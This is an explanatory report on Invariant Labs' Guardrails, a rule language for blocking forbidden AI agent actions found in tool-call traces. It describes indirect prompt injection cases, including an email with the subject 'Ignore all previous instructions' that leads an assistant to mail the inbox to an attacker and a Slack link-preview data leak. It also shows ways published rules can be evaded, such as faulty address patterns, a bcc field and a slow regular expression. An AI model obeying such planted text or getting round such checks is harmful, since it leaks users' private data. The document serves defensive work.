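# Invariant Labs' Guardrails: a rule language for AI agent traces and how it was received

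## What the rule language is for and where it came from

Invariant Guardrails is an open-source rule language for restricting what AI agents do, together with a program that evaluates the rules. Invariant Labs, a company that grew out of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, released it under that name in April 2025. A first version of the language came out in 2024 as the "policy language" of a tool for scanning agent logs. A developer writes down patterns of behaviour that an agent must avoid, such as reading a mailbox and then writing to a stranger. The program checks the record of the agent's actions for these patterns and reports an error when it finds one, so that the software around the agent can stop the action.

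### An email assistant and its trace

In this report, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives a request, chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again, until it treats the task as finished. For example, an email assistant might have two tools: get_inbox, which fetches the messages in the mailbox, and send_email, which sends a message. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request with the name of a function and its arguments. For send_email, the arguments are a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the function and returns the result, called the tool output.

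The trace records, in order, the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and the tool outputs from one such run. Developers already relied on traces to find out why an agent had failed, as Invariant Labs noted in *Releasing Explorer & Testing* (2024), though raw traces can run to thousands of lines.

The email assistant example comes from the 2024 README of Invariant Labs' code repository. In the run it describes, the user asks the assistant to reply to Peter's message. The agent calls get_inbox and receives two emails. One is from Peter, who asks whether the user is free tomorrow. The other is from an attacker and has the subject line "Ignore all previous instructions". The agent then calls send_email to send the attacker an email with the subject "User Inbox".

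The attacker's email is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant, because anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of it by sending an email. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's email as text, and it can't reliably tell which of them it should obey.

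A guardrail is a check that runs outside a model, inspects the model's inputs or outputs, and can block what it finds. Its designers must decide what it should look at.

### Why one message at a time is not enough

Before Invariant's work, developers commonly defended against prompt injection by collecting known attacks and using them to improve the model's instructions, train the model further, or train a separate classifier to label text as safe or malicious. In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, the workshop paper behind the language, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) objected that all these methods depend on recognising an attack, and so remain open to attacks unlike those in the training data.

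They illustrated the point by running a detector from the security company ProtectAI over five rows of customer feedback. In one harmless row, a customer praised the product and mentioned a token, and the detector labelled it an injection with a score of 0.99. Another row told the agent to put a secret token into a web address, and the detector passed it as safe with a score of 0.59. Five rows are too few to give an error rate, but they show that a plainly worded attack can get through, and an attacker who can submit feedback repeatedly needs only one success.

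A better classifier would not remove the other difficulty, which is that a sequence of steps can cause harm even when no single step looks wrong. The assistant normally starts by reading the inbox, and the user has it to send email. A filter that judges each tool call alone must either allow both actions or make the assistant useless by blocking one. But once get_inbox has run, the agent holds both private data and text from strangers, and send_email can send that data out. Whether the email is dangerous depends on the recipient and on what the agent has read before, which can't be determined from the email alone.

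Balunović and colleagues found a less obvious case in products that people were using. An agent reads customer feedback in a spreadsheet and sends its user a summary over Slack, the workplace messaging service. The summary goes only to the user, so no data appears to leave the company. By default, however, Slack opens links in messages to show a preview. A customer can write feedback that tells the agent to include a link to the customer's own server, with the contents of the spreadsheet encoded in the address. When Slack fetches the preview, the server receives those contents. Balunović and colleagues reproduced the attack on two widely used agent systems, which they did not name, and reported that the providers fixed the fault after disclosure.

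The practitioner's post *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI* (2025) also concludes from this case that sending a link to Slack is benign, but that sending one after reading a spreadsheet is a known way of stealing data. A flat ban on link previews would prevent this theft too, but it would also block previews in messages that contain nothing from any document, which a check with access to the whole trace can allow.

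### One rule, read aloud

Here is the rule that Invariant Labs wrote in 2024 for the email assistant, with the variables renamed and the error message shortened:

```
raise "email to a stranger after reading the inbox" if:
    (read: ToolCall) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!Peter$).*$" })
```

The rule reports an error if the trace contains a call to get_inbox and a later call to send_email whose recipient is anyone other than Peter. It matches the run described above, and the program returns one violation, which points to the email addressed to the attacker.

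The rule checks what the agent does, not the text of the attacker's email, so it still matches if the attacker rephrases the instruction, translates it or hides it in invisible characters. This is the main attraction of the approach, which Balunović and colleagues describe as imposing "hard constraints" on the agent's actions.

The rule is imprecise because the arrow in its second line, the flow operator, represents only the order of events. The paper defines it as holding when the agent has seen one event before it reaches the other, so a match does not establish that anything from the inbox ended up in the email. The rule also matches if the user reads the inbox through the assistant and then asks it to write to Anna about lunch. Somebody then has to widen the list of permitted recipients or accept the interruption.

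The paper's "guarantee" means that an action the program passes violates none of the written rules. That is of no use if a rule fails to catch what it was meant to catch. Invariant Labs' post announcing Guardrails contains such a rule, a version of the email rule meant to catch any message to an address outside ourcompany.com. Its pattern checks only the first character after the @ sign and treats the address as internal if that character appears anywhere in "ourcompany.com". The rule therefore catches an email to someone at evil.com but misses one to someone at attacker.com, because "ourcompany.com" contains an "a". Another rule in the same post has a correct pattern for the same purpose, so the fault is in the example, not the language. The faulty version later appeared at the start of the project description in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, the page for version 0.3.5 of the software.

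### From ETH Zurich to a policy language

Invariant Labs came out of academic research on machine learning security and program analysis, the study of what a piece of software can do. The computer science professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr founded it in 2024 with three of their graduates, according to *Invariant Labs*, an entry in the start-up database parsers.vc. The graduates appear to be Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Mislav Balunović. Snyk, the security company that bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, named Fischer and Beurer-Kellner as leaders of Invariant Labs alongside the two professors. *Current Thesis Students and Interns*, a page from ETH's SRI Lab, lists Balunović as a co-founder and chief technology officer. Invariant Labs' own team page lists Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, Fischer as chief executive and the professors as advisors. The two pages probably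 date from different times.

The repository was created on 8 May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev presented their paper that July at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. On 12 August, Fischer (2024) announced in *ETH Spin-Off* that Invariant Labs had become an official spin-off of the university.

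The paper's central idea comes from information flow analysis, a branch of program analysis that tracks whether private data can travel from a source, such as a password file, to an untrusted destination, such as a network connection. Balunović and colleagues applied this idea to agents by analysing the trace. The source is a tool output that contains private data, and the destination is a tool call that can send data outside. They had no notation for developers to state which combinations to forbid, so they designed one.

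In its 2024 README, Invariant Labs named Datalog, Rego and Python as models for the rule language. Datalog is a logic query language in which rules derive facts from a database of facts. Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a program that makes authorization decisions in cloud software, such as whether a user may delete a file. Rego seems to have been the starting point. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a blog post of 25 July 2024, credits only Open Policy Agent. Beurer-Kellner also traced the idea to Open Policy Agent in *Guardrails* (2025), posted on the forum Hacker News under the name lbeurerkellner. The language looks like Python because Invariant Labs wanted it to be familiar to machine learning engineers.

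### From analyzer to Guardrails

The Invariant Security Analyzer was the first product to contain the language. In 2024, Invariant Labs described it as a security scanner that developers could run over recorded traces to find out what had gone wrong, or build into the agent's loop to check the trace before and after every tool use.

Invariant Labs soon dropped the word "security" from the tool's name and called it the Invariant Analyzer for AI Agent Traces. The new name appears in a later README stored by Ecosyste.ms, which lists the last code change as 21 August 2024. Invariant Labs had also moved debugging to the top of the list of uses, and now suggested the same rules for finding runs in which a coding agent had got stuck, for example by repeatedly scrolling down through a file. The project was still small, with 88 stars on GitHub.

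On 17 December 2024 the company released two companion tools: Explorer, a viewer for traces, and Testing, a library for writing automatic tests of agents. Testing came in a package with the name invariant-ai on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The history of that package is a little untidy:

- Version 0.0.1, which PyPI lists as Invariant Labs' *Invariant testing*, contained only the testing library. The company withdrew it with the explanation that it "was broken". Its instructions also told users to install a package with a different name, invariant.
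- A later release, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, put Testing, Explorer and the Analyzer together. Its one-line summary on PyPI was "Invariant policy language", although the language was only one part of the bundle.
- By version 0.3.5 the description is about Guardrails alone.

The order of events suggests that the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) turned a scanner for developers into a security product. MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. With MCP, the developer of the email assistant does not need to write get_inbox and send_email, because a mail company can run a server that offers both to any agent that supports the standard. But the agent then depends on tools, and descriptions of tools, that strangers have written.

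On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* warned of "tool poisoning", an attack that hides malicious instructions in a tool's description. The company then released mcp-scan, a scanner for MCP servers, and *Introducing MCP-Scan* invited worried readers to sign up for early access to Guardrails. The full release of Guardrails came on 17 April 2025, according to the date in *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI*.

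### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The core of the language did not change. A rule still begins with "raise", lists conditions on events in the trace and uses the arrow for order, and the standard example still pairs get_inbox with send_email. The April 2025 announcement adds some vocabulary, such as a way to count repeated calls and a detector for copyrighted code.

The larger change was in where the rules run. In 2024, a developer who wanted live protection had to add the check to the agent's code by hand. In 2025, Invariant Labs put the rules into Gateway, a proxy that sits between the agent and its model or tool servers. For traffic to the model, the developer now changes one web address in the agent's settings instead of changing its code. This also made the product usable by security staff who look after agents they did not write.

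The company's claims became more modest over time. In July 2024 it wrote of "provably secure" agents. The 2025 announcement promises "expressive deterministic rules", and the product documentation, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Security*, describes policies as a mixture of deterministic and fuzzy rules. The later wording is more accurate, because many useful rules call a detector, a built-in function that estimates whether a text contains, say, personal data or an injection, and the detector's mistakes can make the rule wrong. For example, the sample program for version 0.3.5 forbids sending email after visiting a website only if an injection detector gives the page a score above 0.7, so it relies on the kind of classifier that the 2024 paper had criticised.

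The older instructions use the command Policy.from_string, which in 2024 loaded a set of rules for checking a trace inside the developer's own program. In version 0.3.5, the command of that name, imported from the package's analyzer module, evaluates the rules through Invariant's hosted service and requires a key. Developers who want to keep the evaluation and the contents of the inbox on their own machine have to use LocalPolicy instead.

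## How a rule is written and matched against a trace

### The trace as a list of events

The program that evaluates rules receives a trace as a list of messages in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The format derives from the one OpenAI uses for chats, as Invariant Labs notes in *Agents and Traces*, so many developers already have logs that come close to it. Here is one entry from such a list, in which the model asks for the ten latest emails:

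```
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": "Looking for urgent mail.",
  "tool_calls": [{
    "id": "4",
    "type": "function",
    "function": {"name": "get_inbox", "arguments": {"n": 10}}
  }]
}
```

The tool's answer follows as a separate entry with the role "tool". Rules can refer to three types of event:

| Type | Fields | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Message | role, content, tool_calls | text from the user, the developer's instructions or the model, with any tool calls the model made |
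| ToolCall | id, type, function (name and arguments) | one request to run a tool |
| ToolOutput | role, content, tool_call_id | the result of one tool call |

A single JSON entry can yield more than one event. Invariant Labs' 2024 README, *Invariant Security Analyzer*, includes a command that prints a trace as the program interprets it. If an assistant message contains a tool call, the command lists the message first and then the call as a separate event.

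Because of this separation, a rule that checks only message content does not cover the arguments of tool calls, such as the text of an outgoing email. One of the company's standard examples forbids any message whose content mentions Voldemort. Under that rule, the agent could still send somebody an email about Voldemort, as long as the accompanying message did not use the name.

A ToolOutput has no field for the tool's name. To link an output to get_inbox, the program needs the identifier in tool_call_id, which points back to the call. The field is optional, and some of the sample traces in Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls* omit it. Developers who assemble traces by hand should include it, because without it the program can't reliably match a rule about one tool's output.

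It is also unclear whether a rule about messages covers tool outputs. In 2024 the two types were separate. The 2025 documentation defines ToolOutput as a kind of Message, which in Python would mean that a check on every Message includes every ToolOutput. But according to a comment on the same page, the check covers only user, system and assistant messages. This matters for a rule that looks for passwords, since a password is at least as likely to appear in a file the agent has read as in something the user typed. Writing a separate rule for each type avoids the ambiguity.

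### Building a rule line by line

The shortest useful rule has one variable and one condition:

```
raise "the agent sent an email" if:
    (send: ToolCall)
    send is tool:send_email
```

The text after "raise" is the error message. The first line of the body declares a variable, send, of type ToolCall. The program tries every tool call in the trace as the value of send, without the explicit loop a programmer would write in ordinary Python. Each assignment of events to variables is a binding. The second line tests each binding, and the rule reports an error if a binding passes every test.

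Lines in the body have an implicit "and" between them, so each extra line narrows the rule. Within a line, the writer can use "or" and "not", as in Python. Because the rule describes forbidden behaviour, a condition that is too strict lets harmful actions through, while a missing condition blocks harmless ones.

The implicit "and" also applies to declarations, because a binding needs a value for every variable. *Agents and Traces* contains a sample rule that declares a Message, a ToolCall and a ToolOutput. This rule can't match a trace in which the agent never called a tool, whatever the messages contain. A comment beside each line says, in effect, that it checks every event of that type, so a reader could take the rule for three independent checks, but those should be written as separate rules.

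To restrict the arguments of a call, the writer adds a pattern in braces after the tool's name:

```
send is tool:send_email({ to: "alice@mail.com" })
```

The pattern for an argument can be a piece of text or a regular expression, a notation for text patterns in which a full stop matches any character and ".*" matches any run of characters. It can also be a list, which the program compares position by position, or an asterisk, which accepts any value. A label in angle brackets, such as <LOCATION>, calls a detector that checks whether the argument contains that kind of content.

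Invariant Labs points out that the program checks only the arguments that the pattern names. This keeps rules short, but a rule about "to" ignores every other argument. If the send_email tool also accepts a "bcc" argument for hidden recipients, an attacker can have the agent put an approved address in "to" and an outside one in "bcc". The rule's author therefore has to know all of the tool's arguments.

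A condition can also refer to a field directly. The expression `send.function.arguments.to == "Alice"` checks whether the `to` argument is "Alice", and `send.function.name in ["send_email", "delete_file"]` matches a call to either tool.

The symbol ":=" gives a name to an intermediate value. Invariant Labs used it in 2024 for a rule that allows the assistant to answer an email but not to write to anyone else. With the variables renamed, the rule reads:

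```
raise "wrote to someone other than the sender" if:
    (read: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_email
    send is tool:send_email
    sender := read.content.sender
    (mail: dict) in send.function.arguments.emails
    mail.to != sender
```

The fifth line of the body introduces the variable mail, which ranges over the items in a list rather than over events in the trace, because this version of send_email can send several emails in one call. The program tests each one. The last line compares a value from one event with a value from another, so the developer doesn't need to keep a list of trusted people.

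The rule relies on get_email returning structured data with a field called "sender", which the 2024 format allowed. In the 2025 documentation, the content of a tool output is either a string or a list of text and image pieces. If a developer copies the older rule, read.content.sender may therefore no longer refer to anything.

### Predicates, parameters and custom errors

The 2024 README describes three further features for larger sets of rules. The first is the predicate, a named condition that several rules can share:

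```
is_affirmative(m: Message) :=
    "yes" in m.content or "true" in m.content
```

A rule can then include the line is_affirmative(msg) instead of repeating the test. The program applies the condition literally, so this predicate accepts "I sent it yesterday", which contains the letters "yes", and rejects "Yes, I will", because matching is case-sensitive. The README's sample rule for the predicate also contains a mistake, since it declares the variable as msg but tests m.role.

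Parameters let a rule use facts that the trace doesn't contain. Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an agent that answers questions from a company's documents. A table at the top of the policy gives Alice the role of user and Bob the roles of user and admin. Users may see public material, and admins may also see internal material. The rule checks whether the person named in input.username may read each passage that the search tool returns. The same trace containing an internal passage therefore violates the rule when Alice is asking but not when Bob is. Because the surrounding software supplies the name, an attacker can't change it by planting text in a document.

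A rule can raise a custom error to give the software around the agent more detail about a violation. The plain form of `raise` passes only a message. The longer form, `raise PolicyViolation("...", call=send)`, also attaches the offending event, and developers can import error types from their own projects. The software can then handle each kind of violation differently, for example by removing forbidden passages from a search result or alerting an administrator.

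All three features date from the 2024 analyzer. *Reference for Rule Writing*, Invariant Labs' short reference for the 2025 product, covers none of them, and every rule in it raises a plain message. The features may still work, but developers should test them before relying on them.

### A complete match

The following rule applies these elements to the email assistant. It forbids the assistant to write to anyone outside ourcompany.com once it has read the inbox:

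```
raise "inbox contents may have left the company" if:
    (read: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email
    recipient := send.function.arguments.to
    not match("^[^@,; ]+@ourcompany[.]com$", recipient)
```

The `match` function compares text with a regular expression. The expression in the last line accepts only a single address at ourcompany.com.

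Suppose the trace contains these events:

| No. | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | the user asks the assistant to tell Ann about a delay and then handle urgent mail |
| 2 | ToolCall | send_email to ann@gmail.com |
| 3 | ToolOutput | result of event 2: email sent |
| 4 | ToolCall | get_inbox |
| 5 | ToolOutput | result of event 4: one email from Bob, a colleague, and one from an attacker |
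| 6 | ToolCall | send_email to bob@ourcompany.com |
| 7 | ToolCall | send_email to backup.desk@yahoo.com |

The assistant messages that carry the calls are events too, but the table leaves them out because the rule doesn't refer to them. The variable read can be either of the two tool outputs, and send can be any of the four tool calls, so there are eight candidate bindings:

| read | send | First condition that fails |
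|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | order: the output comes after the call |
| 3 | 4 | read is tool:get_inbox, since event 3 came from send_email |
| 3 | 6 | read is tool:get_inbox |
| 3 | 7 | read is tool:get_inbox |
| 5 | 2 | order: the email to Ann went out before the inbox arrived |
| 5 | 4 | order: the agent requested the inbox before receiving it |
| 5 | 6 | the recipient test, since Bob's address is internal |
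| 5 | 7 | none |

One binding survives, and the rule reports a violation. In the format that Invariant Labs uses in the package description for version 0.3.3, the result would be:

```
AnalysisResult(errors=[
    ErrorInformation(inbox contents may have left the company)
])
```

The email to Ann also went to an outside address, but it causes no error because the agent had not yet seen the inbox.

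Event 1 doesn't affect the result, because the rule doesn't check what the user asked for. Invariant Labs' tutorial *Securing Agents with Rules* illustrates this, probably unintentionally, with two sample traces in which the agent does what its user wants. In the first, the user asks for a reply to Peter, and the rule is meant to stop the agent from writing to peter@external.com. In the second, the user asks for a report to the manager. The inbox contains an injection, but the agent ignores it and writes to manager@company.com as requested. The rule is meant to report this email too, because it forbids sending any email after a suspicious one.

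### Several matches at once

If the agent had written to two outsiders after reading the inbox, two bindings would satisfy the rule. It is unclear from the documentation whether the program would return two errors. *Agents and Traces* describes the rule's logic as applying to every event of the declared type, and the longer form of "raise" attaches a particular event to the error, which makes most sense if each binding produces its own error. The sample results in Invariant Labs' 2024 README and the package description can't confirm this because no rule in them matches more than once.

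Whether a rule raises one error per binding makes little difference for blocking an action, since one error is enough, but it matters to anyone who counts errors. If the agent reads the inbox twice and then sends one email to an outsider, the rule has two bindings, one for each reading. With one error per binding, a report would show two violations for a single email.

Trying every combination also causes trouble for the rule about replying only to the sender. Suppose the assistant reads an email from Peter, reads another from Anna, and then replies to Peter. The reply passes when paired with Peter's email, but the program also pairs it with Anna's. Peter did not send that email, so the rule reports a violation. The rule works as Invariant Labs intended only while the assistant has read mail from one person. To fix it, the developer would need a way to tell which email the agent was answering,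 such as a send_email argument that holds the original message's ID.

### Plain text or regular expression

The 2024 README is inconsistent about how the program reads a pattern in quotation marks. According to its table of patterns, plain text such as "Alice" matches an argument equal to that text, and a regular expression needs the letter r before the opening quotation mark. But the README's first example, the rule against emailing anyone but Peter, omits the r from "^(?!Peter$).*$", a regular expression that matches anything except the word "Peter". If the table were right, the rule would match only an email to a recipient whose name was that exact string of symbols, yet the README shows a violation for the email to the attacker.

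The program probably treats all quoted patterns as regular expressions, as both the printed result and the later examples suggest. Invariant Labs puts regular expressions in plain quotation marks in the April 2025 announcement and mixes the two styles in the 2025 reference. In Python, the r only changes how the language reads backslashes, which doesn't support the distinction in the table.

On that reading, the pattern "alice@mail.com" also matches alice@mail.community if the comparison works like Python's standard one, which doesn't require the text to end where the pattern does. In a rule that forbids writing to Alice, this would block a few extra addresses and do little damage.

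The opposite mistake is worse, because if some version of the program tests plain text for equality, a rule with a regular expression in plain quotation marks never matches anything, and the developer sees no error. It is safer to put the r before every regular expression and to use "==" for exact comparisons, since both mean the same thing on either reading.

### Address patterns that let outsiders through

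Several of the company's published examples are meant to separate internal addresses from external ones, but most fail for some addresses. This matters because developers tend to start from published examples.

The pattern in the April 2025 announcement, ".*@[^ourcompany.com$].*", tests only the first character after the @ sign. Invariant Labs evidently meant the square brackets to exclude a whole domain, but in a regular expression they match a single character, and the caret excludes the characters listed after it. The rule therefore reports an email to gmail.com but misses yahoo.com, outlook.com and proton.me, whose first letters all appear in "ourcompany.com". In the worked example, this pattern would have removed the last binding, and the email to the Yahoo address would have gone out without an error.

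The tutorial's first rule has a different fault. It reports an email if `not match(".*@company.com", call.function.arguments.recipient)` is true. According to Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*, a longer guide to the language, `match` wraps Python's `re.match`. That function requires the pattern to fit from the start of the text but allows anything after it. An address at company.com.example.net therefore counts as internal, and the owner of example.net can create that subdomain. The full stop in "company.com" also matches any character, so an address at company-com.net passes too.

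The announcement uses a better pattern elsewhere: "^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$". The part in parentheses means "unless the text ends in @ourcompany.com", and the dollar sign, now outside square brackets, marks the end of the text. This pattern handles any single address correctly but fails if the tool accepts several recipients in one string, since an attacker's address can come first and a colleague's last.

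The rule in the worked example avoids these problems by describing the permitted address completely. Before the @ sign it allows any characters except another @ sign, a comma, a semicolon or a space, and after the domain the text must end. The next table compares the four approaches under Python's rules for regular expressions, with ourcompany.com as the domain throughout:

| Recipient | Announcement, faulty pattern | Tutorial, match without an end | Announcement, better pattern | Complete address |
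|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann@ourcompany.com | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| x@gmail.com | reported | reported | reported | reported |
| x@yahoo.com | missed | reported | reported | reported |
| x@outlook.com | missed | reported | reported | reported |
| x@proton.me | missed | reported | reported | reported |
| x@ourcompany.com.example.net | missed | missed | reported | reported |
| x@gmail.com, ann@ourcompany.com | reported | missed | missed | reported |

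A developer who prefers to keep the test inside the braces can write the same condition as an argument pattern:

```
send is tool:send_email({
    to: r"^(?![^@,; ]+@ourcompany[.]com$).*"
})
```

Both versions are strict enough to report some harmless emails, but these false alarms are easier to notice than a leak. They report an email to two colleagues at once, and one addressed to "Ann <ann@ourcompany.com>". A company whose tool produces such recipients would have to extract the individual addresses before the test.

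The corrected patterns put the full stop in square brackets so that it matches only a full stop. A backslash before the full stop is more common, but backslashes can change meaning when a developer moves a rule. The 2024 README uses the pattern r"^[^@]*@(?!acme\\.com)" to report emails to anyone outside acme.com. The two backslashes are right if the rule sits inside an ordinary Python string, because Python turns them into one. If a developer pastes the rule into a separate file, both remain, and the pattern looks for an actual backslash in the address. No address contains one, so the rule reports every email, including those to acme.com. Even inside a Python string, the rule doesn't report emails to acme.com.example.net, although the comment beside it describes a test of how the address ends.

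The function match also causes problems in rules about other kinds of text. *Advanced Guardrails* has a rule with the error message "Must not link to example.com" and the condition match("https?://[^\s]+", msg.content). The pattern fits any web address, not just those at example.com. Because match starts at the beginning of the text, the rule catches only messages that open with a link and misses "See https://example.com". The function find, which Invariant Labs describes in the same guide, returns every occurrence of a pattern in a text and is a better choice here.

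## What the language takes from Datalog, Rego and Python, and what it leaves out

### One rule in three languages

A developer could have written most of the email assistant's rules in Datalog or Rego, the two query languages that Invariant Labs named as models alongside Python. Suppose that, once it has read the inbox, the assistant may write only to Bob. In Invariant's language the rule is:

```
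raise "wrote to someone other than Bob" if:
    (read: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    read is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email
    send.function.arguments.to != "bob@ourcompany.com"
```

A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. The facts below record the relevant events from the worked example. Capitalised words are variables, and ":-" means "if":

```
output(3, "send_email").
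output(5, "get_inbox").
email(2, "ann@gmail.com").
email(6, "bob@ourcompany.com").
email(7, "backup.desk@yahoo.com").

violation(Read, Send) :-
    output(Read, "get_inbox"),
    email(Send, To),
    Read < Send,
    To != "bob@ourcompany.com".
```

From these, Datalog derives one new fact, violation(5, 7). Rego takes the trace as a JSON document instead:

```
package mail

violation contains [r, s] if {
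    some r, s
    input.events[r].type == "output"
    input.events[r].tool == "get_inbox"
    input.events[s].type == "call"
    input.events[s].tool == "send_email"
    r < s
    input.events[s].to != "bob@ourcompany.com"
}
```

Rego numbers list items from zero, so it returns the same pair as [4, 6].

The matching comes from Datalog. In all three versions, the author states conditions on two events and the program performs what database engineers call a join, looking for pairs that satisfy those conditions.

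According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, Rego extends Datalog to structured documents such as JSON. A Rego rule can therefore read a field nested inside a tool call, while in Datalog someone must first flatten the trace into facts. Open Policy Agent also describes policies as queries that "enumerate instances of data that violate the expected state", which is a fair description of a Guardrails "raise" rule.

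Rego also keeps policy outside the application. Quarkus, a framework for Java programs, has an example in which a Rego policy scores prompts to a language model against a list of suspicious phrases, and the security team can update the list without changing the application. Invariant Labs likewise argues that its rules let one team maintain the agent and another maintain the rules.

The language takes its appearance from Python, including the indentation, the dots between field names and the words "in", "and" and "or". The resemblance can mislead readers, because in Python "is" tests whether two names refer to the same object, and a comparison on its own line has no effect. One of Invariant Labs' 2024 samples puts print(call1, call2) among a rule's conditions, presumably to display each binding as the program tries it. Python's print returns None, which counts as false, so that line would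 stop the rule from ever matching unless the program makes an exception for print.

A company that already runs Open Policy Agent could write its agent rules in Rego, but it would have to build the event types, the arrow, the link from a tool output to its call, and the detectors, all of which Invariant's language provides.

### Recursion and derived facts

In Datalog, a derived fact such as violation(5, 7) is added to the database, and other rules can build on it. An Invariant rule raises an error, and the documentation has no example of another rule using that error as a condition. Predicates partly make up for this by letting several rules share a named test.

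Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. Suppose that payroll.csv must not leave the company and that the agent can copy files. One fact and one rule cover every copy:

```
secret("payroll.csv").
secret(New) :- copied(Old, New), secret(Old).
```

If the agent copies payroll.csv to a.csv and then a.csv to b.csv, the rule marks a.csv and then b.csv as secret, and it would do the same for any number of further copies.

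None of Invariant Labs' guides contains a predicate that calls itself. Without recursion, a developer has to write a separate rule for each length of chain. This one covers a single copy:

```
raise "emailed a copy of the payroll file" if:
    (copy: ToolCall) -> (send: ToolCall)
    copy is tool:copy_file({ source: r"^payroll[.]csv$" })
    send is tool:send_email
    send.function.arguments.attachment == copy.function.arguments.target
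```

The rule catches an email with a.csv attached but misses one with b.csv. A second rule, with three event variables, would catch b.csv, but the agent could then make another copy.

The lack of recursion is less serious than it sounds, because the arrow's "earlier in the trace" already spans chains of any length. A rule against every outside email after the agent has touched payroll.csv also catches emails of b.csv, along with outside emails that have nothing to do with payroll. Recursion would therefore mainly prevent false alarms within a single trace. The arrow doesn't help if the agent emails b.csv in a later run, because that run's trace doesn't include the copying. A Datalog system that kept the facts from both runs could still follow the chain.

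*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a Datalog-based system called FORGE and claims that, unlike earlier tools including Invariant Guardrails, FORGE lets policies use recursive relations and follow dependencies from one agent to another. Rego rejects rules that refer to themselves and offers built-in functions such as `graph.reachable` for common cases. Invariant Labs may have followed Rego on recursion.

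### "Or" and "not"

A developer can easily express alternatives, either with "or" inside a condition or with several rules, which together forbid whatever any one of them matches. But with three kinds of private source and four ways for data to leave, each with its own conditions, writing a rule for every pair would take 12 rules. Defining one predicate for sources and another for exits reduces these to a single rule, as long as all the sources are the same type of event.

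Negation is more limited. In the published examples, "not" reverses a test on values that the rule has already found, as in "not match(...)" or "not empty(...)". None of the examples uses it for the absence of an event, which many sensible policies depend on: no payment without approval, no deployment without tests. Suppose the assistant has to call an ask_user tool before it sends an email. A developer might try this:

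```
raise "sent an email without asking" if:
    (ask: ToolCall) -> (send: ToolCall)
    ask.function.name != "ask_user"
    send is tool:send_email
```

The rule actually looks for an email that follows some call other than ask_user, and it gets two of these three traces wrong:

| Tool calls in order | Should the rule report it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| ask_user, send_email | no | no |
| get_inbox, ask_user, send_email | no | yes, because get_inbox comes before the email |
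| send_email | yes | no, because nothing comes before the email |

Datalog with negation handles the case in two steps:

```
asked(Send) :-
    call(Ask, "ask_user"), call(Send, "send_email"), Ask < Send.
violation(Send) :-
    call(Send, "send_email"), not asked(Send).
```

The program first finds every email that follows a question and then reports the other emails. It must finish the first step before it applies "not", a requirement known as stratification. This rules out circular definitions, such as one that makes a call safe if it isn't risky and risky if it isn't safe. GitHub's *QL language specification* specifies the same semantics for QL, a Datalog dialect used to search source code for faults.

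Invariant's language could express the policy if a predicate could declare its own event variables, or if the count function, which limits repeated events, accepted a maximum of zero. The guides show neither form. Until a developer has tested one of them, it is safer for the software around the agent to record the user's consent and pass it to the rule as a parameter.

### Whether evaluation always finishes

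A plain Datalog program always terminates. Its rules can only combine values already in the facts, so seven event numbers allow at most 49 violation pairs, and the program stops when no rule can add another fact. An Invariant rule that calls no functions should also terminate, since a finite trace has finitely many bindings.

Function calls remove the guarantee that evaluation will finish. In 2024, Invariant Labs advertised an "extensible architecture" to which developers could add their own checkers, and a checker written in Python can loop forever or wait for a server that never responds.

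Even the built-in match function can be slow, because Python's regular expressions work by trial and error. The pattern "^(a+)+$" matches any text made up only of the letter a. If the text is 30 a's followed by a b, there are 536,870,912 ways to divide the a's into groups, and Python may try them all before reporting no match. An attacker who knows that a rule applies such a pattern to incoming email can stall the check with one short message.

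Rules can also call classifiers, and Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* lists in its contents a chapter called "LLM-as-Guardrail", on rules that call a language model. These calls normally finish, but they can be slow or fail, and a language model may return different results for the same trace. *Guardrails in Gateway*, the company's guide to running rules in its proxy, sets no time limit for a check and does not explain what happens if a detector fails to respond.

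Opaque functions also make it harder to analyse a set of rules before they run. FORGE can check its Datalog policies for contradictions and redundant rules, as *NOMOS* (2026) notes, although FORGE's developers reported no figures for how often these defects occur. Invariant Labs instead offers an interface for testing rules on traces, which reveals a fault only if somebody thinks of a trace that exposes it.

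### Forbidding some actions or permitting some

Invariant rules only forbid actions, so the program allows any action that no rule matches. In its tutorial, Invariant Labs writes that rules limit an agent to a "safe and intended subset" of what it can do. A list of prohibitions does that only if its author has thought of every dangerous action. For example, if the company that runs the mail server adds a forward_email tool, the existing rules about send_email don't cover it.

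A developer can reverse the default for tools by forbidding everything outside a list:

```
raise "tool not on the approved list" if:
    (call: ToolCall)
    not match("^(get_inbox|send_email|ask_user)$", call.function.name)
```

Now forward_email causes an error until somebody approves it. The approved tools still need rules for their arguments, such as the test for company addresses in the worked example. The list also doesn't affect the agent's ordinary messages, which can reveal private data without a tool call.

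Allowing only certain sequences of actions is harder, because the rule would have to forbid every other sequence. The research language in *Sapien* (2026) instead blocks tool calls by default. A policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and a call goes ahead only if it continues one of them. Rego supports both styles. Many Rego policies open with "default allow := false" and then state the conditions for permission.

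Allowing by default suits a general assistant, whose users ask for things nobody listed in advance. It also lets a security team add one rule to an agent it didn't write, without first listing everything the agent legitimately does.

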